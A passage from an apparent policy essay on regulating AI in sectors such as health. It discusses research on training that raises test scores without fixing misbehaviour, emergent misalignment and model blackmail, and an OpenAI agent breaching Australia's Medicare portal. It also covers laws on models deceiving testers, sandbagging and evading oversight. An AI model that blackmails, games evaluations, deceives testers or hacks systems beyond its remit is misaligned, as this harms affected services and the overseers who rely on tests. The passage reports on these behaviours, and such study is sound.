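| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also explaining its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About the same as with 85 million |

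Training on cases like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the developer loses a warning sign while most of the problem remains. In the advice data, a person faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, so the data looked much less like the test. Training on the advice data still improved the test score as much, using one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model did best in a broader assessment.

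The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which states how the model should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories were about blackmail.

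Pressure from a sector regulator looks more like the training that failed to carry over. A developer can learn from a benchmark for triage assistants which cases count, and the obvious way to score better is to train on similar cases. The model may then handle those cases well without changing in any other respect. If one of the cases was meant to reveal a deeper fault, such as a habit of telling nurses what they want to hear, the regulator may also no longer be able to use it to detect that fault.

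A developer could instead choose the broader method and teach the model why a nurse needs to hear an unwelcome answer. The FDA couldn't distinguish the two methods using the scores, so it couldn't reward the better one. The better method isn't necessarily more expensive, since it took far less data in Anthropic's experiment. But those tests measured ethical conduct, and training on advice about ethics won't teach a model to recognise sepsis. Most of the work used small and mid-sized Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards.

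### When narrow training does spread

Training a model to behave badly in one subject can make it behave badly in unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. Afterwards it gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as praising the idea of AI ruling over humans. The original model gave no such answers. When the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared, so the model seems to have learned from the apparent intent as well as from the code.

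Later studies used subjects that sector regulators supervise. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight models, each on one of three kinds of text: bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some of the models gave misaligned answers to general questions up to 40% of the time, and over 99% of their answers were coherent, so the models hadn't broken down. Even a model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, showed the effect.

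OpenAI researchers found much the same in GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They traced the resulting misalignment partly to a pattern of internal activity that also appears when the model processes the words of morally dubious characters. Training on a few hundred good examples restored the model's behaviour.

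These results matter to any device company that adds its own training to a rented or downloaded model. Suppose a company trains on old phone-line transcripts in which staff often played down symptoms to keep people out of hospital. It would expect some bad triage advice, and its tests should catch that. It probably wouldn't expect the model to become less honest about unrelated things, and the FDA's tests wouldn't measure that. Real transcripts contain far more good advice than the researchers' data did, so the effect might be weak or absent, but the company couldn't rule it out with a medical benchmark.

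Keeping the damage within one subject takes effort. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner and colleagues tried to make a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. They succeeded only when they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. A developer could use a similar penalty to preserve a general model's behaviour on other subjects while making a medical version of it, and a device regulator could reasonably ask whether the developer had done so.

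There is much less evidence for the reverse, that good medical training makes a model good in general. The few hundred good examples repaired a model that the researchers had just damaged, which doesn't show that such examples would improve an undamaged one. Leading models have also already been trained on a vast amount of sound medical advice, so more of it may have little effect on their character. Anthropic's experiment gives the best reason for optimism, but the training that carried over there was about values and reasons, which no sector regulator has asked developers to teach.

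### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in September and said that, at that stage, nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

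Albanese was angriest that OpenAI took months to tell the government, which he called "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government may have caused some of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

The known harm was small, but it occurred in one of the most heavily regulated sectors. Rules for firms that use AI would not have caught it, even if Australia had adopted every rule described so far. A device regulator would have reviewed AI products sold to hospitals, but nobody had sold this agent as a medical product. A validator would have tested the models that the health agency used, but the agency was the agent's target, not its user. The agency had no supplier contract under which it could demand an incident report, and no purchase it could threaten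 to cancel.

Ordinary security rules for the portal could have helped, because a well-protected system keeps out agents as well as people. But those rules put the whole burden on the victim. They don't require the developer to stop its agent from attacking a health service, to notice when it has done so, or to phone the people affected.

### Rules that bind the developer directly

Several newer laws put duties on developers and name some of the traits that sector rules miss. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring,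 if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

But SB 53's thresholds are high. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and several of its reportable incidents require death or injury. The Medicare breach probably would not have met these thresholds, since no personal information is known to have been lost. California also has no particular reason to pass a report on to the Australian government.

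New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million. At its October revenue rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about seven minutes, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

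Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor visiting the developer could examine what happens before a model's release, which a device company never sees. Yearly visits are rather infrequent for this, though, since a developer may train, use and replace a model between two of them.

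The safety and security chapter of Europe's Code of Practice is for developers of the most capable models. Signatories agree to assess a short list of serious risks, including loss of control and offensive hacking, throughout a model's life. The chapter treats a model's tendencies, such as misalignment with human intent, as possible sources of those risks. Signatories also agree to minimise the chance that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly. This comes closer to addressing evaluation awareness than anything in device, bank, car or aviation rules. Signatories have days to report serious incidents, with about five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If the Medicare breach had happened in Europe and counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it before the end of June or early in July.

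Unlike sector regulation, these laws largely let developers write their own frameworks, and the authorities that receive the reports are new to the subject. The FDA can keep a device off the market until it has seen enough evidence, whereas none of the three state laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The developer laws cover more of the relevant traits than sector regulation does, but they give authorities less power to demand good answers about them.

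The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has instead used an old power over unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

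The law on deceptive practices covers what a company tells its customers, so it applies to the developer's honesty more than the model's. If a developer advertised that its model behaves the same in use as in tests, the FTC could ask for the evidence. A developer could protect itself by saying less, as it can with contractual warranties. The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic may still affect the model itself. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned the probe could change how it designs its models. Hospitals and games studios would then both get the changed model, though neither had asked for it.
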